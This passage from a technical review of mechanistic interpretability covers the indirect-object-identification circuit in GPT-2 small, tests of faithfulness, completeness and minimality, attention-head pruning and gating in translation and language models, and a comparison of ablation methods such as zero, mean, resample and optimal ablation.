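$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the reversed one. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, and reversing both makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it usually prefers "Mary". Adding words to the start of the sentence barely changes the logit difference, so the position signal probably represents the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than an absolute position.

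The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so earlier heads must add its position to the information at the second "John". Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", as induction heads would. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 supply the keys for 5.5 and 6.9. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less focused attention and act mainly through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

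To check that the duplicate token and induction heads were the source of the position signal, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with the names in different positions. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Using sentences with different names in the same positions lowered it less than 8% as much.

### From an effect to a name

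Wang and colleagues used ablation to locate the heads and connections in this circuit. To name a head, they looked at where it attended, proposed a function, and designed a test for that function. This part of the method is qualitative, and the evidence is much better for some names than for others.

The name movers passed a test of their weights. On random sequences, the previous token heads attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Of the duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to earlier copies of the current token, but 0.10 did not stand out. Wang and colleagues still call 0.10 a duplicate token head because it attends to earlier occurrences of repeated names in web text. They say they ran out of time to check whether the weights of the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens and copy position information.

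Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads by Olsson and colleagues' definition, because they show both prefix matching and copying on random sequences. But in this circuit, they provide a position for the S-inhibition heads to use, whereas an ordinary induction head would raise the logit of "went". Wang and colleagues did not work out how heads 5.5 and 6.9 do this. The label "induction head" correctly describes their behaviour on repeated text, but not their role in this task.

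*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, without considering what those parts compute. The paper also extends path patching to test a whole set of connections at once. A researcher states which paths from input to output matter, then gives every other path input from an unrelated text. If the statement is correct, the model's loss should stay the same.

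They tried this on the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. It explained only 28.2% of the effect, on a scale where 0% means treating the induction heads as irrelevant. When they also let information about the relevant tokens pass through other first-layer heads, the figure rose to 48.6%. The measure is strict because it compares the loss on each token and doesn't let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Even so, an account can be correct in outline and leave out more than half of what the heads contribute.

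### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. For a set of heads $C$, they mean-ablated every head outside $C$, using averages over three-name sentences from the same template. Let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference that remains, and let $M$ be the full model, for which $F(M)=3.56$.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full model. The gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in this test. When they ablated every MLP except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't perform the task alone.

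Faithfulness is also too easy to satisfy. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three less focused heads, had a gap of only 0.1. If faithfulness were the only criterion, it would be the better explanation.

Completeness is meant to catch circuits that leave out heads the model uses. The researcher removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and checks that they still perform alike:

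$$\text{incompleteness}=|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

In the hypothetical model from the first section, head B takes over when head A is missing. A circuit with A but not B would be perfectly faithful, matching the model's logit difference of 3.0. But removing A from both would lower the circuit's logit difference to 1.0 and leave the model's at 3.0, giving an incompleteness of 2.0.

The score should be small for every $K$. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Their circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and the 13-head circuit did much worse. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that increased the incompleteness. On these sets, the score reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, and the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the 13-head one.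 One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why such mixtures produced high scores.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be necessary. For each head $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a difference:

$$\text{minimality}=|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

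Removing head 5.5 lowers the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97 when the other three induction heads have already been removed. For two of the backup heads, the change is only 0.04. The circuit passes the test because every head changes the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. However, 1% is a low threshold, and the researchers could choose the most favourable $K$ for each head.

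Because the score uses absolute values, a head can also count as necessary when removing it improves the result. This is expected for the negative name movers, and removing 10.7 after 11.10 raises the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. But it also happens with 9.6, a name mover with one of the largest direct effects in the model and a copy score above 95%. Removing 9.6 after 9.9 and 10.0 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, probably because backup heads more than make up for its loss.

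Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit more strictly in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They asked whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often, whether removing the circuit removes all information relevant to the task, and whether every connection in the circuit is necessary. The IOI circuit failed all three tests. About 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the minimality result above, because Shi and colleagues removed connections instead of heads and didn't search for a favourable $K$. The circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

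The 87% figure depends on how the researchers measured it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Results also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The 87% is better read as the result of one reasonable procedure than as the proportion of the mechanism that the circuit explains.

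### A circuit that begins with a ranking

A researcher can also rank the heads first and look for connections afterwards. Rai and Ganguly (2026) did this in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a small particle-physics transformer with 16 attention heads. The model classifies jets (sprays of particles from a collision) by whether they came from a top quark.

Rai and Ganguly trained five copies of the model and set each head's output to zero in turn. They ranked the heads by how much the logit difference for top-quark jets fell, and took the top six as their candidate circuit. Removing head 0.1 caused the largest drop (1.49), followed by head 1.3 (1.47), in the numbering used above. The ranking was stable across the five copies.

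Rai and Ganguly measured the circuit's performance by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. With the other ten heads zeroed, the circuit's six heads reached 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. They report this as 97.3% of full performance, but random guessing would score 0.5, and relative to that baseline the six heads recover about 94%. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 out of 200 did at least as well as the chosen six. The ranking therefore found a good set, though not the only one, and Rai and Ganguly did not test whether it was minimal.

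They also used what they call path patching to find out how the heads work together. They inserted a head's output from a normal run into a run on a corrupted jet and measured how far the result moved back towards normal. Based mainly on these scores and on how similar the heads' outputs were, they labelled two heads as sources, three as relays and one as a readout.

The labels are less certain than the ranking. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who held the other heads fixed, Rai and Ganguly let later components recompute, so their "direct effect" is closer to a total effect. They also divided each result by the difference between the normal and corrupted runs, which averaged only −0.068. Head 0.1's score of 4.25 is therefore a shift of about 0.29 in the logit difference, while the average scores for the two kinds of jet are about 6 apart near the end of the model. However, the signs of the scores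 stayed the same with a second method of corrupting the jets.

One label also conflicts with the measurements. Rai and Ganguly say that all three relay heads attend to pairs of particles with a high combined mass, as a top quark's decay would produce. They measured this for two of the heads. For the third, head 1.1, they report a slightly negative correlation between attention and a closely related property of the pairs. They had grouped the heads partly because their outputs are similar, which doesn't guarantee that their attention is.

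Patching suggests that head 1.3 is useful only in combination with other heads, which the ranking couldn't show. Heads 0.1 and 1.3 are nearly equal in importance, but transplanting 0.1 alone gives the model an AUC of 0.868, while transplanting 1.3 alone moves the result in the wrong direction. Adding 1.3 to a circuit that already has four other heads raises the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947.

### One task in one model

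Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, because an explanation that works on one dataset may fail on another. The IOI circuit explains average behaviour on 15 templates. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running the model on all 9 million sentences that fit half of the templates' name orders. The model got the task wrong for a noticeable share of names, including Lisa, but the mean logit difference doesn't show these failures.

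Wang and colleagues used their account to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. They inserted a short sentence about Mary before the final clause, and the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The prediction was correct, though they admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

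Repeating "Mary" also exposed a limit of the circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the original circuit outperforms the full model on such sentences. Its duplicate token heads receive information only from the second "John", so it doesn't detect the second "Mary". Restoring the missing connections brought the circuit's performance much closer to the model's, and the circuit still used all its original components.

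Larger changes to the task can require a different circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created variants of IOI by changing the number of people, the sentence structure or the type of name. They used an automated search to find a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of circuits worked in both directions, and for one pair, neither circuit worked on the other's sentences.

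A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while mixing several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of arithmetic and an unrelated memory task in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the memory task, about as well as or better than circuits found for each task separately. Most of its connections also appeared in at least one of those separate circuits. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would have seen no sign of the error in the score.

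It is also unclear how well this kind of tracing works in larger models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads with direct effects on the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a circuit in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", given examples in the prompt.

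They found about 90 "reader" heads that attend to the labels of matching examples. In Qwen3-4B, ablating 20 readers together lowered the logit difference by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The most important single reader contributed only 0.09. No head in the model contributed more than 0.2 directly, so a logit difference of 1.3 requires at least seven heads.

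Gao and Gao tested faithfulness at the position where the model gives its answer. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the logit difference. With 110 more heads, the circuit did better than the full model, partly because some of the heads they left out work against the right answer. They did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, which counts a head as necessary if it matters once others are gone. Their evidence for what the reader heads do therefore applies to the group as a whole, and they describe most of its members by what the group reads and writes.

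## Ranking heads by the damage their removal does

Before most circuit analysis of language models began, researchers were already ranking heads by how much removing them hurt performance. The approach goes back to two studies from 2019, both largely about machine translation. Michel and colleagues disabled heads in trained models without further training. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, kept training the model while removing heads, and also recorded what the remaining heads attended to.

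The translation models in both studies have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Encoder heads attend within the source sentence, decoder heads attend within the translation so far, and encoder-decoder heads attend from the translation to the source. Both groups measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

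### Removing one head at a time

Michel and colleagues' main translation model, from English to French, has six layers with 16 heads of each kind per layer. They also tested BERT, a Google model with 144 heads that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. BERT's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each head in turn, they set its switch $\xi_h$ from the first section to 0, left the others at 1, and ran the test set again.

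The intact translation model scored 36.05 BLEU. Removing a single encoder head changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and four of those removals raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain was 0.24. At a 1% significance threshold, about one of the 96 tests would be significant by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real, though small.

Removing heads one at a time doesn't show whether a model can lose many at once, so Michel and colleagues also tried keeping only the best head in one layer and removing the other 15. In most layers this made little difference, but in the last encoder-decoder layer it lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, more than a third of the model's score. The decoder cannot attend to the source sentence after that layer.

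They also repeated the one-head test on a second dataset for each model, from a different domain. They found that the effects on the two datasets correlated at more than 0.5 and concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important. This conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation and both datasets tested the same task.

Researchers still use the one-head test. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) masked each head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and measured the rise in loss on reasoning problems. In Llama-3, a few heads had very large effects, mostly in layers 11–14 and near the first and last layers, while most heads in layers 15–27 had almost none. The effects were more even in Mistral. Removing a head occasionally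 produced a huge loss on a few examples, so they took the median over several subsets of the problems to keep those examples from determining the ranking.

### A faster score from gradients

The one-head test needs a separate run over the data for every head. Michel and colleagues therefore also used a score that needs only one forward and one backward pass for all the heads together. It measures how sensitive the loss $L$ is to a small change in a head's switch:

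$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The average is over texts $x$. The switch affects the loss only by scaling the head's output, so the chain rule gives, with every switch at 1,

$$\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}=\sum_i \mathrm{head}_h(x)_i\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{head}_h(x)_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the token positions. Each term is the dot product of what the head writes and the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The score is zero if the head writes nothing, or if it writes only in directions that don't affect the loss. Michel and colleagues took the absolute value before averaging, because otherwise texts on which a head helps would cancel out texts on which it does harm. They also rescaled the scores within each layer.

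Ablation moves the switch from 1 to 0, while $I_h$ depends only on the loss's slope at 1. The two agree if the loss is linear between those points, which it often isn't.

The slope of the loss can differ greatly from the damage done by removing a head. Suppose a toy model chooses between "Mary" and "John", and one head supplies the entire logit difference $a$. Scaling that head's output by a switch $\xi$ makes the logit difference $a\xi$. If "Mary" is right, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-a\xi})$, and its slope at $\xi=1$ is $-a/(1+e^{a})$. When $a$ is large, both the loss and the slope are close to zero at $\xi=1$, but removing the head makes the model give each name 50%, which raises the loss to 0.69.

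| Head's contribution $a$ | Loss with the head | Loss without it | Ablation effect | $I_h$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 on one text, −0.5 on another | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.25 |

For a contribution of 0.5, the two measures nearly agree. For a contribution of 4.0, the model assigns 98% probability to "Mary", so slightly weakening the head's output would barely matter, but without the head the model would do no better than chance. In the last row, the head helps on one text and hurts on the other, so its average ablation effect is close to zero, but it has the highest $I_h$ of the three. Ranking the three cases by $I_h$ reverses their order under ablation.

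A slope can also fail to reflect compensation by other heads. If a backup head takes over only after most of head $h$'s output is gone, $I_h$ can be large even though removing $h$ does no damage.

### Removing many heads

Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole model in order of increasing $I_h$, 10% at a time. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeably hurting performance, which fell sharply after that. For BERT on three other classification tasks, the limit was 50% to 60%.

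Pruning heads in order of $I_h$ worked better than pruning them in order of the measured effect of removing each one. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports a similar result for its own score, which estimates how much each attention connection contributes to the model's decision. That score ordered heads about as well as the gradient score did, and much better than the change in accuracy from removing one head. A likely reason is that most single removals change performance so little that their order is determined by noise. A head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others will also look unimportant when removed alone, though the model clearly uses its output. Because the gradient score worked well for pruning, later researchers adapted it as a baseline for automated circuit discovery.

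The effect of pruning also depended on the kind of attention. When Michel and colleagues pruned only encoder heads or only decoder heads, the model still scored around 30 BLEU with a fifth of those heads left. But translation broke down once they removed more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads.

Repeating the pruning throughout the training of a smaller translation model showed that differences in importance between heads develop during training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

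### What the important heads attend to

Voita and colleagues studied translation from English into Russian, German and French, with 48 heads in each encoder. They began by ranking the heads without removing any, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the score of the model's top choice for the next word and divides it backwards among the components that produced it. If a neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of inputs $u$, each input receives the share

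$$w_{u\to v}=\frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'}W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

If a neuron's value of 4 is the sum of 3 and 1, the two inputs receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The procedure continues back to the encoder heads, ignoring the network's nonlinear functions. A head's relevance is the sum of its neurons' relevance divided by the total for its layer.

In each layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the others. Voita and colleagues looked at attention patterns, especially those of the high-ranking heads, and found three roles:

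| Role | Test |
|---|---|
| Positional | The head's largest attention weight falls on the same neighbouring position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time |
| Syntactic | The head finds a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the relation's most common relative position |
| Rare words | The head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence |

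One head, for example, attended from verbs to their direct objects 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the positional rule. Every model had a rare-word head in its first layer, and it was by far the most relevant head there. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. These figures exclude sentences made up entirely of very common tokens.

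The positional heads were largely the ones that ranked highest for relevance. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Voita and colleagues looked for roles mainly in high-ranking heads and may have missed equally clear roles in low-ranking ones. Their pruning experiment was a better test because it selected heads without using the roles.

### Pruning with learned gates

Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and trained the model to translate well with as few open gates as possible. The natural penalty is the number of gates that aren't zero, known as the $L_0$ norm. But this number jumps from one integer to the next, so training by gradients can't reduce it. They replaced each gate with a random variable between 0 and 1 that has some probability of being exactly 0 and some probability of being exactly 1. The penalty is then the expected number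 of open gates, which changes smoothly:

$$L(\theta,\phi)=L_{\text{translation}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_h\bigl(1-P(g_h=0\mid\phi_h)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\phi$ is the gate settings, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping a head. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a head stays only if it lowers the loss by roughly 0.01 or more. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could use the result as an ordinary model with fewer heads.

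Voita et al. (2019) started from a fully trained translation model and continued training the encoder together with gates on its heads. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of the pruned encoder heads. On a standard English–Russian dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. On a simpler dataset of subtitles, they removed 44 with a loss of 0.25 BLEU.

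The surviving heads mostly had identifiable roles. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, every role was still present, and heads with positional and syntactic roles were removed last. Voita and colleagues concluded that specialised heads are the most important. Their study is valuable because it both describes what heads attend to and checks which of them remain after pruning.

When all three kinds of attention had gates, training closed the gates on encoder heads first and kept encoder-decoder heads longest, in line with Michel and colleagues' results. A model with 75 of its 144 heads performed as well as the original. Training a new model from scratch with the same arrangement of heads gave slightly worse translations, and the gap grew as the number of heads fell. So some heads that a trained model can do without seem to be useful during training.

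### Fine-tuning changes the question

Voita and colleagues removed 79% of their encoder heads with almost no loss in performance, while Michel and colleagues saw performance drop after removing 20% of the heads in their translation model. The two studies used different models and removed different kinds of heads, but Voita and colleagues also let the remaining encoder weights adjust. Their experiment therefore shows which heads a model can learn to do without. Test-time ablation instead measures the effect of removing a head from a model that has not adapted to its absence.

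The two tests would probably disagree about head C in the first section's hypothetical model. Removing C ruined the predictions, but with some fine-tuning, the later heads that relied on its output could adapt to its absence. A gate might then turn C off with little harm to the predictions.

The appendix of *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) uses this difference to explain an apparent contradiction. In another 2019 study, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads without retraining and found that the most important head in each layer usually wasn't interpretable. The appendix conjectures that interpretability and importance go together mainly when the other heads can adapt. It argues that adaptation is the more realistic condition, since nobody trains a model to withstand the loss of a single head. After enough fine-tuning, however, the surviving heads no longer correspond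 to the original ones.

Voita and colleagues found that as the number of heads fell, some functions "drifted" to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntax. The final set of heads therefore shows that the encoder needs something to track syntax, but it is less reliable evidence of which head did so in the original model.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, removed this difficulty by learning gates while keeping the model's weights frozen. They fitted the gates twice for each task, once with slight pressure to keep heads and once with slight pressure to remove them. A head helps with the task if its gate stayed open both times, interferes with it if the gate stayed closed both times, and is irrelevant if the gate was open under the first pressure and closed under the second. In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 63% of heads were irrelevant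 to a set of syntax tasks and 65% to commonsense questions, but only 39% to mathematics.

When Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each model and task, changing only the random seed, the results varied a lot. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. For syntax, at most 1.5% of any model's heads helped in every run. Many different sets of heads were sufficient for the task, so a single run of gate pruning finds only one of them, and the heads it leaves out may still be useful.

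### Clear behaviour, little importance

Later studies don't support a general rule that heads with recognisable behaviour matter most. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), researchers pruned 34 of a model's 64 heads without much loss. All the heads that attend to a fixed relative position survived, as Voita and colleagues' results would suggest, but the pruning removed an interpretable head they had labelled "location". Removing a single head did more damage in the pruned model than in the original, so a head's importance also depends on how many others remain.

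The most common counterexample in current models may be the attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the special token at the start of the text. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head can put them on this token when nothing else is relevant. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored every head in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B by its average attention to this token. They then removed the heads one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing high-scoring heads made almost no difference to accuracy, while removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it.

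Sok and colleagues also removed many sink heads together. Removing 12.5% of the heads from Gemma-3-4B lowered its average accuracy on eight tests from 64.8% to 64.1%. With 25% removed, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its loss on ordinary text rose by about 1 nat, a large increase. Some heads that contribute little to multiple-choice answers evidently matter for predicting text. Induction heads also attend to the start token when they find no earlier match, so a head can look like a sink on one kind of text and be useful on another.

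### How many heads a task needs

Neither 2019 study explains how many heads a model should be able to lose. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) address this in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, using a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal made from $F$ hidden features. A single attention layer with $H$ heads learns to pick out that vector.

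Early in training, the heads all learn the average signal and remain alike. They then diverge and learn the other features one after another, starting with the strongest. This fits Michel and colleagues' observation that heads begin about equally important and become unequal later. When Sagitova and colleagues removed heads one by one after training, they could take out about $H-F$ of them without a significant loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. With eight heads and four features, they could remove about four.

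They observed this number in simulations but did not prove it. Their model has only one layer and no residual stream, and nobody knows how to count the features that a translation encoder needs, so the rule can't yet predict a figure like 38 of 48. Even when the toy model keeps one head per feature, heads with ordinary softmax attention learn mixtures of several features instead of handling one each.

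### High scores with small effects

A ranking can also put heads at the top whose removal does little. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ is a product of three quantities:

$$S_{k,h}=\Delta_{k,h}\,C_{k,h}\,\alpha_k$$

$\Delta_{k,h}$ is the head's direct effect on the choice between "injection" and "benign". $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share among all the layers. A head scores highly only if all three are large, and the sign of its score shows which answer it favours.

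To check the score, Bouger and colleagues removed the six heads that ranked highest on correctly detected attacks. The classifier missed 257 more attacks out of roughly 10,000, and its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by only 0.014, to 0.898. Removing the six heads that ranked highest on correctly accepted harmless prompts lowered F1 by 0.009.

Bouger and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate. The score might also be selecting the wrong heads. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because they compared the full score only with rankings based on $\Delta$ or $C$ alone. For harmless prompts, removing the heads chosen by $\Delta$ alone lowered F1 by 0.015, which was more damage than removing those chosen by the full score.

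### What a ranking leaves out

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which heads affect a task but not why they matter, and the same is true of the other rankings. A head whose removal lowers BLEU by 0.5 could have almost any function, including one that isn't specific to translation.

The roles that Voita and colleagues assign to heads supply part of what is missing, but they describe only where a head attends (the QK circuit) and leave out the OV circuit. Attention patterns alone can mislead. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* describes a small model trained to reproduce sequences of brackets. The model was more than 96% accurate, and one of its layers attended neatly to closing brackets. That pattern does not help copy a sequence, and the model could have copied its input through the residual stream without using attention at all.

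To learn what the head that finds a verb's direct object contributes to a translation, researchers would also have to test what it writes, as Wang and colleagues did for name movers.

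## How the replacement value, the metric and the controls change the result

Michel and colleagues removed heads by setting their output to zero, while Wang and colleagues replaced the output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The two methods can give different estimates of the same head's importance. The estimate also depends on how the damage is measured and which other heads are used for comparison. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit.

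### Five replacement values

Let $A(x)$ be a head's output on a text $x$, and let $M(x)$ be the model's predicted probabilities. $M_A(x,a)$ is the prediction when a researcher sets the head's output to $a$ and lets later components recompute. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the damage by the loss gap, which is the average KL divergence between the two predictions over the texts $X$ in a task:

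$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X,a)\bigr)$$

The five common kinds of ablation differ only in the value of $a$. For example, suppose a head outputs a single number $a$, which is normally 3 when "Mary" is the right answer and 1 when "John" is. Later components turn this number into a logit difference of $4(a-2)$ between "Mary" and "John", so the model gives the right name a probability of 98%. "Mary" is right in three quarters of the sentences and "John" in the rest. In sentences where no name repeats, the head outputs 2.

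| Ablation | Replacement value $a$ | Value in the example | Loss gap in the example |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | $0$ | 0 | 5.84 |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the average over the task's texts | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Resample | $A(X')$, the output on a random text $X'$ from the task | 3 or 1 | 1.45 |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, the output on an altered version $\pi(x)$ of the same text | 2 | 0.60 |
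| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that gives the smallest loss gap | 2.26 | 0.48 |

Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every text. In the example, later components normally receive values around 2. A value of 0 pushes them so strongly toward "John" that the model gives "John" a probability close to 1 in every sentence.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output and removes whatever varies from text to text. Resample ablation supplies a realistic output, but that output comes from another text and may point to the wrong name. Counterfactual ablation changes less because the altered sentence differs only in its three names, which are unrelated to the originals, so the head can still pass on information about the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues combine mean and counterfactual ablation by using an average over altered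 sentences.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals. No formula gives this constant, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. In the example, the best constant makes the model give "Mary" a probability of 74% in every sentence, which is the intact model's average for that name.

Small details of the procedure can leave information about the input in the replacement value. For example, a head's output can be averaged separately at each token position, but sentences vary in length. The average at the last position of the longest sentence would come only from sentences of that length, so it would help to identify them. Li and Janson therefore use one shared average for all positions from the length of the shortest sentence onwards.

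### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can harm predictions. Deletion removes information that the head carried about the text. Spoofing inserts misleading information through the replacement value. This value may make the model treat the text as a different one, as when resampling puts a "John" signal into a "Mary" sentence. It may also contradict what other components carry, producing a combination that did not occur in training.

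They argue that an importance score should measure deletion alone. The score would then be the smallest loss gap that any uninformative replacement can achieve, because that gap shows how well the model could have done on the task without the head. In the example, losing the head's information raises the loss by 0.48, and spoofing accounts for the other 5.36 of the zero-ablation gap.

Their proof covers what they call total ablation, where the replacement does not depend on the text. This includes zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation.

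1. For a fixed value $a$, let $g(a)$ be the average KL divergence over all texts when $a$ replaces the head's output. By definition, $a^*$ minimises $g$, so the optimal gap is $g(a^*)$.
2. Any other total ablation draws its replacement $R$ from some distribution. Zero and mean ablation are the cases in which $R$ always takes the same value.
3. Since $R$ is independent of the text, one can fix $R$, average over the texts to get $g(R)$, and then average over $R$. The loss gap is therefore $\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]$.
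4. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest value being averaged, so $\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]\ge g(a^*)$.

In the example, resampling inserts a 3 in 75% of cases, with an average loss of 0.96, and a 1 in the other 25%, with an average loss of 2.89, so the overall average is 1.45. The third step fails for counterfactual ablation, because the replacement depends on the text and may carry useful information about it. The counterfactual gap can therefore be smaller or larger than the optimal gap.

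The inequality follows almost directly from the definition. The claim that the optimal gap measures only deletion is more debatable, and Li and Janson acknowledge that it isn't quite true. If a head always sends a strong and specific signal, there may be no neutral constant to replace it with. The fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks because redundant mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small show that such mechanisms exist. The constant also depends on the dataset. Its value is 2.26 because "Mary" is usually right, and a different mix of sentences would give a different constant and gap.

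### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the naming task. They ranked the components by loss gap under each ablation method and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average loss gap |
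|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

For the median component, a better constant avoids about 89% of the damage from zero ablation without telling the model anything about the sentence. If the replacement inflated every component's score equally, the ranking would survive, but a correlation of 0.590 means that it changes considerably. (Zero ablation can also reverse the ranking of automated methods for finding circuits.)

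Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the benchmark because the original and altered sentences share most of their tokens, which limits the contradictions that a replacement can introduce. High agreement with this benchmark supports optimal ablation but doesn't prove it right. The median overstates how well the two methods agree. The average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so the methods must differ greatly for a few components with large effects.

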